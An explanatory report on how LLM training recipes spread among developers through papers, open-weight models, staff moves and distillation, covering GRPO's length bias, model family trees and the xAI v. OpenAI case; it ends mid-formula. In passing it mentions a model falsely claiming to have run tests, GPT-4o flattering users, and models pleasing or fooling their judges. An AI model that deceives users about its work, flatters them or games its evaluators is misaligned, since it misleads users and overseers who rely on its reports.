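# How training practices spread among AI developers, and whether choosing them by performance also selects for safety

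## What a training practice is and how developers judge one

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Its developers shape its behaviour indirectly, by choosing the text it learns from, the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters (its billions of internal numbers) and the order of these steps. A training practice, or recipe, is any such choice that developers can reuse on another model, such as a way of filtering web pages or a rule for rewarding correct answers.

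Few developers start from nothing. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of building a small open model called SmolLM3, gives several examples. The Chinese team behind the Qwen models started with the architecture of Meta's Llama, and the makers of Kimi K2 started with that of DeepSeek-V3. A developer who borrows or invents a recipe then has to decide whether to keep it, usually by judging whether the model trained with it is better than the model trained without it. This report calls that a quality judgement. Selection is the process by which developers keep and copy the practices they judge better more often than the rest.

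### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the parameters to make the predictions slightly more accurate. For leading models this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but does not reliably follow instructions. One practice at this stage is quality filtering, in which a small program scores every web page and the developer trains only on the top tenth or fifth.

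The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on requests paired with good answers. People write some of these answers and existing models write others. A developer might include long, written-out reasoning in the examples so that the model learns to work through a problem before it answers. The Allen Institute for AI did this for the reasoning version of its Olmo 3 model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the model's data, code and intermediate versions in full.

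Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, replaces examples with comparisons. The model writes several answers to one request and people choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from thousands of these choices to predict which answer a person would prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common practice at this stage is to charge the model for drifting. Training maximises

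r − βD

where r is the reward model's score, D measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. Without the charge, the model can wander into kinds of text that the reward model never saw and scores badly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that companies rarely run these steps once: they keep collecting preferences and revising the reward model for as long as the product lives. There is also a cheaper variant, direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model on the comparisons themselves and needs no reward model.

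In RL with automatic scoring, the model attempts a maths problem or a piece of code, and a program decides the reward. The program is either an answer checker or a set of unit tests, which run the code and compare its output with the right output. The simplest practice gives one point if every test passes and nothing otherwise. This training can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, points out that an attempt that never occurs earns no reward. The order of training stages is also a practice, and developers disagree about it. The guide notes that developers training for reasoning and for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) often skip preference training, whereas Ettinger and colleagues put their reasoning model through fine-tuning, preference training and automatic scoring in turn.

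### How a team chooses between two recipes

Ideally, a developer would compare two recipes by training a full-sized model with each and keeping everything else the same. Very few developers can afford to do this. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 chips, including 47 days of pretraining, and Ettinger and colleagues had worked out its recipe on models less than a quarter of its size.

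To judge a practice, teams rely on small trial runs, which they call ablations. For SmolLM3, which has three billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, Hugging Face ran trials on a model with one billion parameters trained on 45 billion tokens, which took a day and a half on eight chips. The rule is to change one thing at a time, since otherwise nobody can tell which change affected the result. If the change helps, it becomes part of the baseline for testing the next idea. Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations this way, and together with debugging they used more than half as much computing time as the main run.

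Some of these trials give surprising results. Training on scientific papers, for example, can make small models worse, even though the papers look like excellent material. A trial establishes what a change does only at the size tested. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model can be ruled out with confidence, but a change that helps one may not help a large one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes and measured how often the better of two recipes at a small size was also better at the largest, one billion parameters. Results at 150 million parameters predicted the better recipe about 80% of the time. Roughly one choice in five was therefore wrong, even though the jump in size was much smaller than those commercial developers make.

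A trial also needs a way to measure the result. The easiest measure to obtain is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token, but it can mislead. Text from Wikipedia is easier to predict than text from the open web, so a model trained on it has a lower loss without being more capable. Most teams therefore use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. HumanEval, for instance, has 164 short programming exercises. A benchmark measures how often a model succeeds at those tasks under those conditions, and different teams can use it to compare their results.

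Benchmark scores are less steady than a leaderboard suggests. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that accuracy on one science test varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 saved versions of a single training run, with no change of recipe. Magnusson and colleagues repeated runs of the same recipe with different random starts and found standard deviations of up to two points. Heineman and colleagues also examined which benchmarks are reliable enough for choosing between recipes. They divided the spread of scores between different models by the variation within one model's run. This ratio correlated strongly (0.79) with how often small models' results identified the right recipe, though neither quantity was much use alone. Scores for agents vary more. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts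 at a benchmark of real software repairs and found that a single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was reported. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) documents that the set-up of the test machines can shift such scores by several more points.

Averaging over more runs reduces noise in benchmark scores, but it does not make up for what the benchmarks leave out. When Ettinger and colleagues chose benchmarks for their base model, they gave priority to science, medical and laboratory knowledge, maths and code. That is a reasonable list for a model that cannot yet hold a conversation, but a training recipe that scored best on those benchmarks was shown to be better only in the subjects they covered.

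Preference ratings capture qualities that no answer key covers, such as clarity and tone. A rater, who may be a person or another model, sees two answers and picks one. The pick shows which answer the rater liked on reading it, but not by how much, and it shows whether the answer was true only if the rater could check. It also depends on who is asking and how the question is worded, so a claim that users prefer one model applies only to some users and some questions. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, had AI judges compare pairs of models on coding problems from the standpoint of different users. In one pairing, a model won 3% of comparisons judged for a beginner when the problems kept their original wording, 6% when they were reworded without any particular user in mind, and 77% when they were reworded to suit that beginner.

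Before a launch, a company with a large product can also run a live test by giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing them with everyone else. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. Live testing is the only one of these methods that observes real people with their own problems. But a user who believes a false answer has no reason to click thumbs-down, and the data leave out people who were harmed by the product's output but never used it.

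Finally, staff try the model themselves, in sessions that OpenAI calls "vibe checks". These are useful because a person can notice a fault that nobody thought to write a test for. Outsiders also judge models this way. Of 51 mostly technical volunteers whom Itzhak and colleagues recruited through social media, 86% had come across a model that felt different from what its scores suggested. But such impressions are hard to defend. A writer for Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, describes trying to work out what is wrong with an odd model and ending up doubting his own judgement. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers thought an update to its GPT-4o model seemed slightly off, but the company launched it because the test scores and live results looked good. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users.

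Companies also run safety evaluations, and they choose which results are bad enough to stop a launch. At the time of that update, OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with malicious users seeking harmful help. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. It later promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block.

### An example with two recipes

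Suppose a company building a coding assistant has two candidate training recipes that differ only in how they assign rewards in the last stage. Recipe A's model scores two points higher than recipe B's on a coding benchmark and wins 54% of preference comparisons between the two. Nobody has measured how often either model deceives its users, for example by reporting that it ran a test when it did not.

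A careful engineer would first check whether A's lead could be due to chance. On a benchmark of 500 problems, two points is ten problems, which is less than the smallest difference between runs that Bjarnason and colleagues observed. How much the 54% result means depends on the number of comparisons. If raters liked both models equally, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time with 100 comparisons, but only about one time in 80 with 1,000. Suppose the team repeats everything and the lead holds.

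Then the company will keep A and drop B, because it has two pieces of evidence for A and none for B. Recipe A becomes the baseline for the next round of trials, and if the company publishes its method or releases the model, other developers will start from A as well.

The company did not measure how often each model makes false claims about its own work. A's model might do so in 3% of sessions and B's in 1%, or the rates might be reversed because the habits that make A better at coding also make it check its work. The company would see the same numbers and make the same decision in both cases. The whole field would inherit a more deceptive recipe in the first case and a more honest one in the second, though no one chose either outcome. The result depends on whether the unmeasured trait tends to go along with the measured ones, a relation that the theory of cultural evolution expresses as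 an equation.

### Two questions and three answers

This report covers how training practices spread from one developer to another and whether choosing them by performance also selects the safe ones. The two questions belong together because a bad practice does limited damage if it stays inside one company, but becomes hard even to notice once every developer has copied it, since no model trained without it is left for comparison.

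To make the second question answerable, this report defines safety narrowly, as a low rate of harmful, deceptive or unauthorised behaviour by the trained model. In principle, someone can measure this by watching what the model does. Wider harm is damage from a training practice or its results to society or to people other than the developer and its users. A company might train on people's private data without asking them and still produce a safe model. An honest, obedient assistant might also reduce job openings for young workers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found signs of falling demand for early-career staff in some exposed occupations, such as writing, but no effect on overall employment. The two categories overlap when, for example, a model helps a criminal attack a stranger. This report separates them because a developer has some commercial reason to care whether its model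 lies to customers, but much less reason to consider harm to people who will never be customers.

There are three main views on whether choosing training practices by performance also selects for safety. Optimists think it does, because a model that deceives people or exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and developers drop the practices that produce it. Pessimists think it selects against safety, because precautions take time and reduce performance, and a model can often score better by pleasing or fooling its judges than by doing the job well. Others think the result depends on what developers measure, so safe practices spread where someone tests for the relevant behaviour and unsafe ones spread where nobody does.

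## Spread through papers and open models

Most training practices reach other developers in writing. A team publishes a paper with a formula, an account of its data or a description of the network, and often adds its code. Other engineers add the method to a free software library that many developers train with, and anyone who uses the library can then try it by changing a setting. An interested team runs an ablation to decide whether to keep it. Practices also spread through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A developer who continues training such a model inherits all of its makers' choices at once, including the ones they never described.

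Training practices spread more slowly through papers and open models when large language models were new. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022, covers OpenAI's GPT-3 and eight similar models. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, but nobody deliberately replicated GPT-3 and shared the result until 23 months after the paper, when Meta let researchers request the parameters of OPT-175B. Meanwhile, developers made nine other comparable models by varying the known method, such as by using a larger network or text in another language, but none of them made the parameters widely available.

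Money was the main obstacle. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI's final training run cost about $12 million in computing and that Meta's cost about $1.7 million two years later, because chips had improved and others had published useful methods and software in the meantime. The next obstacle was finding engineers with experience of training at this scale. Developers seldom lacked ideas, because most of them were public. Google and DeepMind were an exception. They had the chips, data and engineers, and mainly lacked the knowledge that such a large language model was worth the expense. They learned this from OpenAI's published results, even though OpenAI did not release the parameters.

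Rethink Priorities also describes a "diffusion cascade", in which one developer keeps a model closed but others publish datasets, smaller models, training software and details of their methods, each of which makes the closed model easier to reproduce. For example, Nvidia's Megatron-LM software supplied a good part of the training code for OPT-175B and for BLOOM, an open model built by an international group of researchers.

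### Where Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 got their methods

By 2024, a leading open model was built largely from methods other people had invented. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists the pretraining methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. It also covers Llama 1, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2, because the newer models build on them. The list includes only methods that the developer used or cited as the inspiration for something it used. The study's main question was whether limits on computing power would slow research, so Barnett also estimated how much computing the experiments in each method's original paper had taken.

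Of the 36 methods on the list, Llama 3 uses 24 and DeepSeek-V3 uses 17. Both use five of them, including the transformer (the network design behind nearly all language models) and AdamW, a procedure for adjusting the parameters during training. DeepSeek developed five of its 17 methods itself and took the other 12 from outside. The true share of borrowing may well be higher, because Barnett notes that developers are more likely to cite work from their own organisation. Barnett doesn't say how many of Llama 3's methods were developed in-house, but six of the 24 came from universities and another from a Chinese company.

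The dates on the list give a rough idea of how long adoption takes. When DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, its 12 outside methods had been public for a median of a little over three years. They ranged in age from eight months, for training the model to predict several tokens ahead, to almost eleven years, for a technique for programming graphics chips. For Llama 3, released in July 2024, the median age across all 24 methods was just under three and a half years, and the newest borrowed method, finishing pretraining on especially good data, had been public for about two months. These figures overstate the delay because a developer may have adopted a method long before in an earlier model, as Meta did with the transformer.

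Thirteen of the 36 methods are more efficient ways of doing the same arithmetic, such as splitting a network across many chips. A developer who copies one of these can train the same model more cheaply, apart from rounding errors. The other 23 can change the resulting model, so any unwanted behaviour would have to come from copying those.

Many of the methods also took little computing power to develop. Barnett estimates that a team with only eight Nvidia H100 chips could have developed about half of them, which helps to explain why a large company finds so much worth borrowing. The estimate covers only the experiments in the published papers, not failed attempts or later tests on bigger models. Barnett's list is also limited to pretraining, whereas one of the most widely copied recipes of recent years is for reinforcement learning.

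### GRPO from DeepSeekMath to its adopters

That recipe is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a maths model with seven billion parameters.

In reinforcement learning, the training program has to compare an answer's reward with the reward that was expected. The usual method at the time, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates the expected reward with a second network called a value model. The value model is typically about as large as the language model, and developers have to train the two together, which takes a lot of memory and computing. It is also hard to train well, because the reward usually arrives only at the end of an answer, yet the value model has to predict it accurately at every token.

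GRPO does without the value model. The language model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of those answers serves as the expectation. Each answer then gets an advantage, a number for how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and mean and std are the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of all the rewards in the group.

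Suppose the model answers a maths problem four times and only the first and last answers are right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5, and because every reward is 0.5 away from it, the standard deviation is also 0.5. A right answer gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1, so the advantages are 1, −1, −1, 1. Training then makes every token of the first and fourth answers more likely and every token of the other two less likely, with a cap on how far a single update can go. If the answers had been all right or all wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

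DeepSeek trained on about 144,000 questions and had the model answer each one 64 times. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, which has grade-school problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, which has competition problems. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test that was not part of this training. The rewards in this first version came from a reward model.

DeepSeek changed that part when it used GRPO for its reasoning models in January 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover them, the company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from the DeepSeek-V3 base model with no fine-tuning beforehand, and used simple programs to reward right answers and the right format. R1-Zero reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek therefore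 began by fine-tuning on a few thousand conversational examples, then applied GRPO with automatic scoring. It followed this with another round of fine-tuning, on about 800,000 samples, and a last stage of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

R1's success led other developers to adopt the recipe. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and its use in R1. A developer could adopt GRPO for either reason without comparing it with the alternatives. Developers also applied GRPO beyond maths. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, describes SWE-RL, which used GRPO to train a model to repair software. A simple rule compared the model's repairs with those made by human programmers, and the resulting model solved 41.0% of a well-known set of real repair tasks.

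Several things made GRPO easy to copy. It needs no second network in memory, although generating many answers to each question takes computing time. The formula fits on one line, and for maths or code the reward can be a short program. Anyone could download a capable base model to start from. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model with a modified GRPO in 27 hours on eight chips, which a university department could afford. The model scored 43.3% on a 2024 American maths competition, which they reported as a new record for models of this kind.

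### The flaw that came with the formula

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect and check its work. Liu and colleagues attributed at least part of the growth to GRPO, which divides an answer's advantage by the number of tokens in the answer before applying it to each token.

If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token of the short answer gets a push of −0.01 and each token of the long one gets −0.001. The long answer's tokens become less likely only a tenth as fast, so over many updates the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. Among right answers, the model is pushed towards short ones, because their tokens get a stronger positive push.

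Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate distortion by giving extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Nearly all the rewards for such a question are the same, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it makes the advantages large. With 64 answers per question, as in DeepSeek's maths model, the division scales up the advantages four times as much for a question with one right answer as for a question with 32. Yet *What Broke & Why* points out that a model can learn the most from evenly split questions.

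Liu and colleagues' repair, which they named Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. They trained a small Qwen model on MATH problems with each version, giving one point for a correct final answer. Answers grew longer with both versions as rewards rose, but only the original formula kept lengthening them after rewards began to level off. Wrong answers on the test sets were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. They found the same difference in length when they repeated the comparison on a Llama model.

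The length division was in use before GRPO. Liu and colleagues found it in all five of the widely used open-source versions of PPO they inspected, some of which were older than GRPO, although the original PPO formula has no such step. *DeepSeekMath* even includes the division in the PPO formula it gives for comparison. Liu and colleagues suspect that the habit came from pretraining, where programs pack text into blocks of equal length. Dividing by a constant is harmless there and keeps the numbers stable. In reinforcement learning, answers vary in length, so the same division distorts what the model is rewarded for.

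Ordinary ablations were unlikely to expose the flaw, because a team that compared the two formulas by accuracy alone would have seen little difference. The visible symptom, longer answers, even looked like progress. The flaw wasted computing time, first for developers and later for users who waited for long wrong answers.

Other work supports the diagnosis but suggests that the bias has limited effects. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) derives the same length bias and adds an experiment with a simpler training method, in which models that learned from both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than models that learned from right answers alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right answers with training on wrong ones, then repeated the comparison with the repaired formula in case the bias had distorted the results. The pattern of results did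 not change.

The fix spread the same way as the flaw, but less completely. *What Broke & Why* presents Dr. GRPO as one of three standard fixes, alongside RLOO and DAPO. *Reasoning Curriculum* adopted DAPO, which divides by the total length of all the answers in a group, so that every token counts equally, but still divides by the standard deviation. *AgentMath* (2025), on training models to do maths with software tools, adopted two other changes from DAPO that loosen the limits on how far the model can move during training, but kept the per-answer length division. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still gives the formula with both divisions, 14 months after Liu and colleagues published their correction. This shows that people were still copying the old version into papers, though it does not prove what the team's code did.

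Liu and colleagues also found that copying had made GRPO's results harder to judge. Most attempts to reproduce R1-Zero started from Qwen models, and some used DeepSeek's prompt template, a fixed wording around each question that tells the model to reason before answering. One small Qwen maths model averaged 33.1% on five maths tests when given the bare questions and 7.9% with DeepSeek's template. After reinforcement learning on suitable practice questions, it reached about 40% either way. A team that used the template would have seen a gain of about 32 points and might have attributed all of it to the recipe, although about 25 of those points only made up for the drop caused by the template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's makers had included question-and-answer text in pretraining, so the model had already learned to answer plain questions.

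### Family resemblance among open models

Researchers can track how a formula spreads by reading papers, but to study how developers build on whole models, they have used Hugging Face, the largest public store of models. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models from the site. Many records name the parent model the developer started from, which let them draw family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 147 members in five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct offspring, only two of which have offspring of their own.

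Laufer and colleagues measured how similar models were by comparing the short structured descriptions that accompany them, which list details such as licence, languages and task. They counted the terms in each description, weighted rare terms more heavily than common ones, and calculated how closely two models' weighted counts matched. Models from the same family were much more alike than models picked at random, and close relatives were generally more alike than distant ones.

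However, two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If the changes were random, the two models would differ more from each other than from the parent, because both sets of changes would separate them. Developers who adapt a model must therefore tend to change the same things in the same direction.

Licences, for example, sometimes change when a developer adapts a model. Among some 320,000 pairs of a parent model and a model adapted from it, about 15% had different licences. Most of the changes were from company licences with conditions, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to licences with few or no conditions. The Gemma licence forbids certain uses, including sexually explicit content, and requires anyone who shares an adapted model to pass on the terms. When a model adapted from Gemma has a different licence, the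 new licence most often has no such rules. Laufer and colleagues think that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. A list of forbidden uses is one of the few precautions a company can attach to a model after releasing its parameters, and if the licence changes, the next developer may never see that list.

The number of listed languages also tends to fall, from many for large base models to one or a few for their descendants, usually including English. This is unsurprising if developers adapt a general model for a particular group of customers.

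Documentation gets thinner from parent model to child. A model card is the page where a developer describes a model's purpose, performance and known risks. On average, the parent's card is about twice as long as the child's, and roughly 30% of adapted models have cards that contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". A warning about the parent can easily get lost this way, and a developer two generations on may not know it existed.

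All of these comparisons use what developers write about their models, not how the models behave. Two sibling models may look alike partly because the same software filled in their descriptions. To find out whether a tendency to deceive or flatter passes from a parent model to its child, someone would have to test both.

### How much developers still publish

Open-weight developers now disclose less about how they made their models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Models whose makers disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, when models without such disclosure were, for the first time, downloaded more than models that met the stricter definition of open source.

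Part of this fall comes from a change in what people download. In the early years, the popular models were small ones for classifying and searching text and images, and their developers usually said what data they had used. Large models that generate text or images now make up much of the download traffic. Whatever the cause of the fall, it has a similar effect on anyone who wants to copy or check a recipe, because they can learn little about the training data from the parameters alone.

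Downloads of open models have also shifted toward Chinese developers. Google, Meta and OpenAI dominated before 2022, but among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American developers for 15.8%. DeepSeek alone accounted for 9.6%. The methods that outsiders can study therefore depend more than before on what a few Chinese companies decide to release.

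Leading closed developers began limiting what they publish some time ago. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI could have published its GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and DeepMind its Gopher paper nine months earlier. It believes both companies waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. In 2022 it gave a 70% chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more secretive about their language models than in the previous three years, and thought this would be good overall because it would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. Barnett's study is consistent with that forecast but does not test it. Barnett chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 partly because their makers had described the training in detail, and warned that the list would miss whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had developed for their closed models.

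Secrecy keeps a harmful recipe from spreading, but it also keeps outsiders from finding its faults. Liu and colleagues could correct GRPO because DeepSeek had published the formula and other teams had published their code. If a closed company's reward formula has a similar fault, only its own staff can notice it. That company can still adopt anything its open rivals publish, so the exchange of written methods becomes one-sided. Its own practices can still get out when employees change jobs or when other developers train on its models' answers.

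## Spread through staff moves and copied outputs

An engineer who changes jobs brings along a lot of know-how that no paper contains. A paper usually gives the settings a team ended up with, but the engineer also remembers which settings made training collapse, which ideas helped a small model but failed on a large one, and which early signs of trouble turned out to matter. Know-how that people pick up by doing the work is usually called tacit knowledge.

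Suppose a paper on RLHF reports its value of β, which sets how strongly training penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. A team with different data will probably need a different value. Someone new to the method might try ten values, each requiring a training run, while someone who has used it before can start near the right value and tell early whether the run is going well.

A well-chosen hire can save a developer a lot of computing by telling its team which experiments to skip. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether developers with fewer chips can match the leaders, reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing for experiments than for their final training runs.

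Outsiders rarely see this knowledge written down, but a lawsuit describes some of it. Elon Musk's company xAI alleges that one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, revealed its methods to OpenAI in a presentation he gave as a job candidate. Li had worked on reinforcement learning and other post-training (everything after pretraining) for the Grok 4 model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, xAI says his slides covered its training recipes, the sources of problems in post-training, the recipes it had tried and which of them worked best, how it trained the model's behaviour, and the faults it had found. No court has established that Li showed any of this to OpenAI. Still, a research paper would normally include the recipe that worked best and leave out most of the rest. The list of faults could matter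 most for safety, because a team often learns about flaws in a reward from a failed run.

### How many people move

Prominent researchers change employers often. Southern's (2026) *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* reports that in June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, to OpenAI and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, to Anthropic. Some researchers return to a former employer. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, took about 20 former OpenAI employees to her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*. Two of her co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. A third, Lilian Weng, left later that year, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* cites a report that she was also rejoining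 OpenAI. Returning researchers could bring back what they learned at the start-up.

Broader counts come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers (Fortune, 2025). It found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic had also kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people carry training recipes with them when they move, Anthropic was gaining more recipes from OpenAI and DeepMind than it was losing to them.

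More recent figures compare all hires with all departures. Fortune (2026), using data from Zeki, reported that DeepMind hired about 12 research and advanced-engineering staff for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two in the third quarter of 2026. For 2025, the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. A fast-growing company will have a high ratio even if it recruits nobody from a rival, so these figures are weak evidence of how much knowledge passes between competitors. Ratios also don't show how many people moved. SignalFire's 8-to-1 ratio could mean that 80 people went one way and ten the other, or eight and one.

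*Pathways to AGI*, a 2026 study of how the leading models came about, maps people and organisations as a network. It describes the network as small and dense, with OpenAI at its centre and more moves both into and out of OpenAI than any other organisation.

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) defines a move as two consecutive jobs at firms with different ultimate owners, dated by the year the second job began. It classifies AI moves by the job the person left, so a physicist's move from a laboratory to a job training language models would not count as one. The data also omit people without online profiles and give a new graduate the same weight as the head of a training team. A larger limitation is that job histories don't show what people knew or whether their new employers changed their training as a result. Knowledge also spreads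 between people who don't change jobs, and Epoch AI lists gossip among researchers as one way this happens.

### xAI v. OpenAI

Most of the leading American developers are in California, where employers have few legal means of stopping staff from taking training methods to another developer. The state voids noncompete clauses, which forbid employees to join a competitor, so a company has to rely largely on trade secret law. xAI's case against OpenAI shows how much a company has to allege before a court will let a trade secret claim go ahead.

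Li resigned from xAI in July 2025 after accepting an offer from OpenAI. According to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets*, xAI accused him of copying confidential documents to a personal system and trying to hide it. At xAI's request, a court then barred him from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that he no longer held its material, and OpenAI withdrew the offer. In a separate suit against OpenAI, xAI cited the departure of eight engineers and executives for OpenAI at around the same time, and encrypted messages between some of them and an OpenAI recruiter. OpenAI (2025) denied improperly encouraging anyone to leave.

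Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 but let xAI revise its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". The complaint described what employees had done before they left, but nothing that OpenAI had done with the material. A lawyer's commentary on Mondaq points out that xAI's early success against Li had weakened its case against OpenAI. Because Li never started at OpenAI, xAI could hardly claim that OpenAI had used his files.

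The revised complaint focused on the recruiting presentation. xAI's first argument was that OpenAI had induced Li, a post-training engineer, to reveal secrets by asking him to present his work to its own post-training staff. Judge Lin rejected this in her order of 15 June. She wrote that asking candidates about past projects is a routine part of hiring, and that if it counted as inducement, any employer who did so could be sued.

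xAI also argued that OpenAI's engineers must have known they were hearing secrets, since the first slide had the word "confidential" on it. For that to follow, Li must have shown the slide or read the label aloud. The engineers must have taken the label to mean xAI's secrets, when Li had also promised OpenAI to keep the recruitment process confidential. They must then have recognised the material as a trade secret and not merely as sensitive. The judge found an obvious innocent explanation at each step, and xAI had alleged no facts to exclude it.

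The claim would have failed even with proof of knowledge. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act covers acquiring, disclosing or using a secret by improper means, and Li's presentation could at most have led OpenAI to acquire one. Courts have held that acquiring a secret involves some active step. A company that merely listens receives the secret passively, and if that were enough, it could become liable just for possessing information. Judge Lin dismissed the case without allowing xAI to amend its complaint again. She ruled on xAI's allegations, so whether Li revealed anything remains undecided.

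In many other states, xAI could have argued instead that an engineer who takes a similar job at a competitor will inevitably use what he knows. California courts refuse to presume this. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a state appeals court reasoned that the presumption would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a noncompete clause, which California does not allow. A company has to show that its rival actually acquired, disclosed or used the secret.

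Apple filed a different sort of complaint against OpenAI in July 2026. According to another Mondaq commentary, Apple alleges that a former engineer downloaded dozens of confidential files from its network while he worked for OpenAI, and that an OpenAI executive asked candidates to bring real parts and prototypes to interviews. If Apple can prove this, OpenAI did much more than listen to what recruits told it. The case concerns hardware, but it helps to show that a developer runs a large legal risk if it asks for a rival's files, and a much smaller one if it hires the rival's engineer and benefits from his judgement. Most tacit knowledge reaches a new employer through such hiring.

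### Why a finished model proves little

If xAI's case had continued, xAI would have needed evidence that OpenAI used the secrets. A third Mondaq commentary explains why such evidence is hard to find with AI. If a salesman takes a customer list and his new employer starts calling those customers, it is easy to infer that the employer used the list. But even a language model's developers cannot trace most of its abilities to particular training choices, and outsiders without access to the company's code, data and records have even less evidence.

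Courts have accepted indirect evidence in other software cases. In one, Autodesk showed that a rival's products had the same bugs as its own. In another, WeRide, a self-driving car company, sued a competitor that its former chief executive had founded. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have independently developed the driving abilities the competitor showed in public ten weeks after a former employee left WeRide. The court accepted this as evidence that the competitor had used WeRide's code, and granted a preliminary injunction.

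Speed is weaker evidence among AI developers, because they often catch up quickly by lawful means. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months. A plaintiff would have to show that its rival moved faster than public papers, ordinary experience and trial and error could explain.

### Distillation step by step

A developer can also copy a rival's model by collecting its answers, without hiring anyone. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The developer first gathers prompts, such as 100,000 maths problems. A program sends each prompt to the teacher and saves the reply, including the written-out reasoning if the teacher shows it. Another program discards replies that are wrong or badly formatted. The developer then fine-tunes the student on the remaining pairs of prompts and replies,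 just as it would on answers written by people. For each token of a reply, training reduces

−ln p

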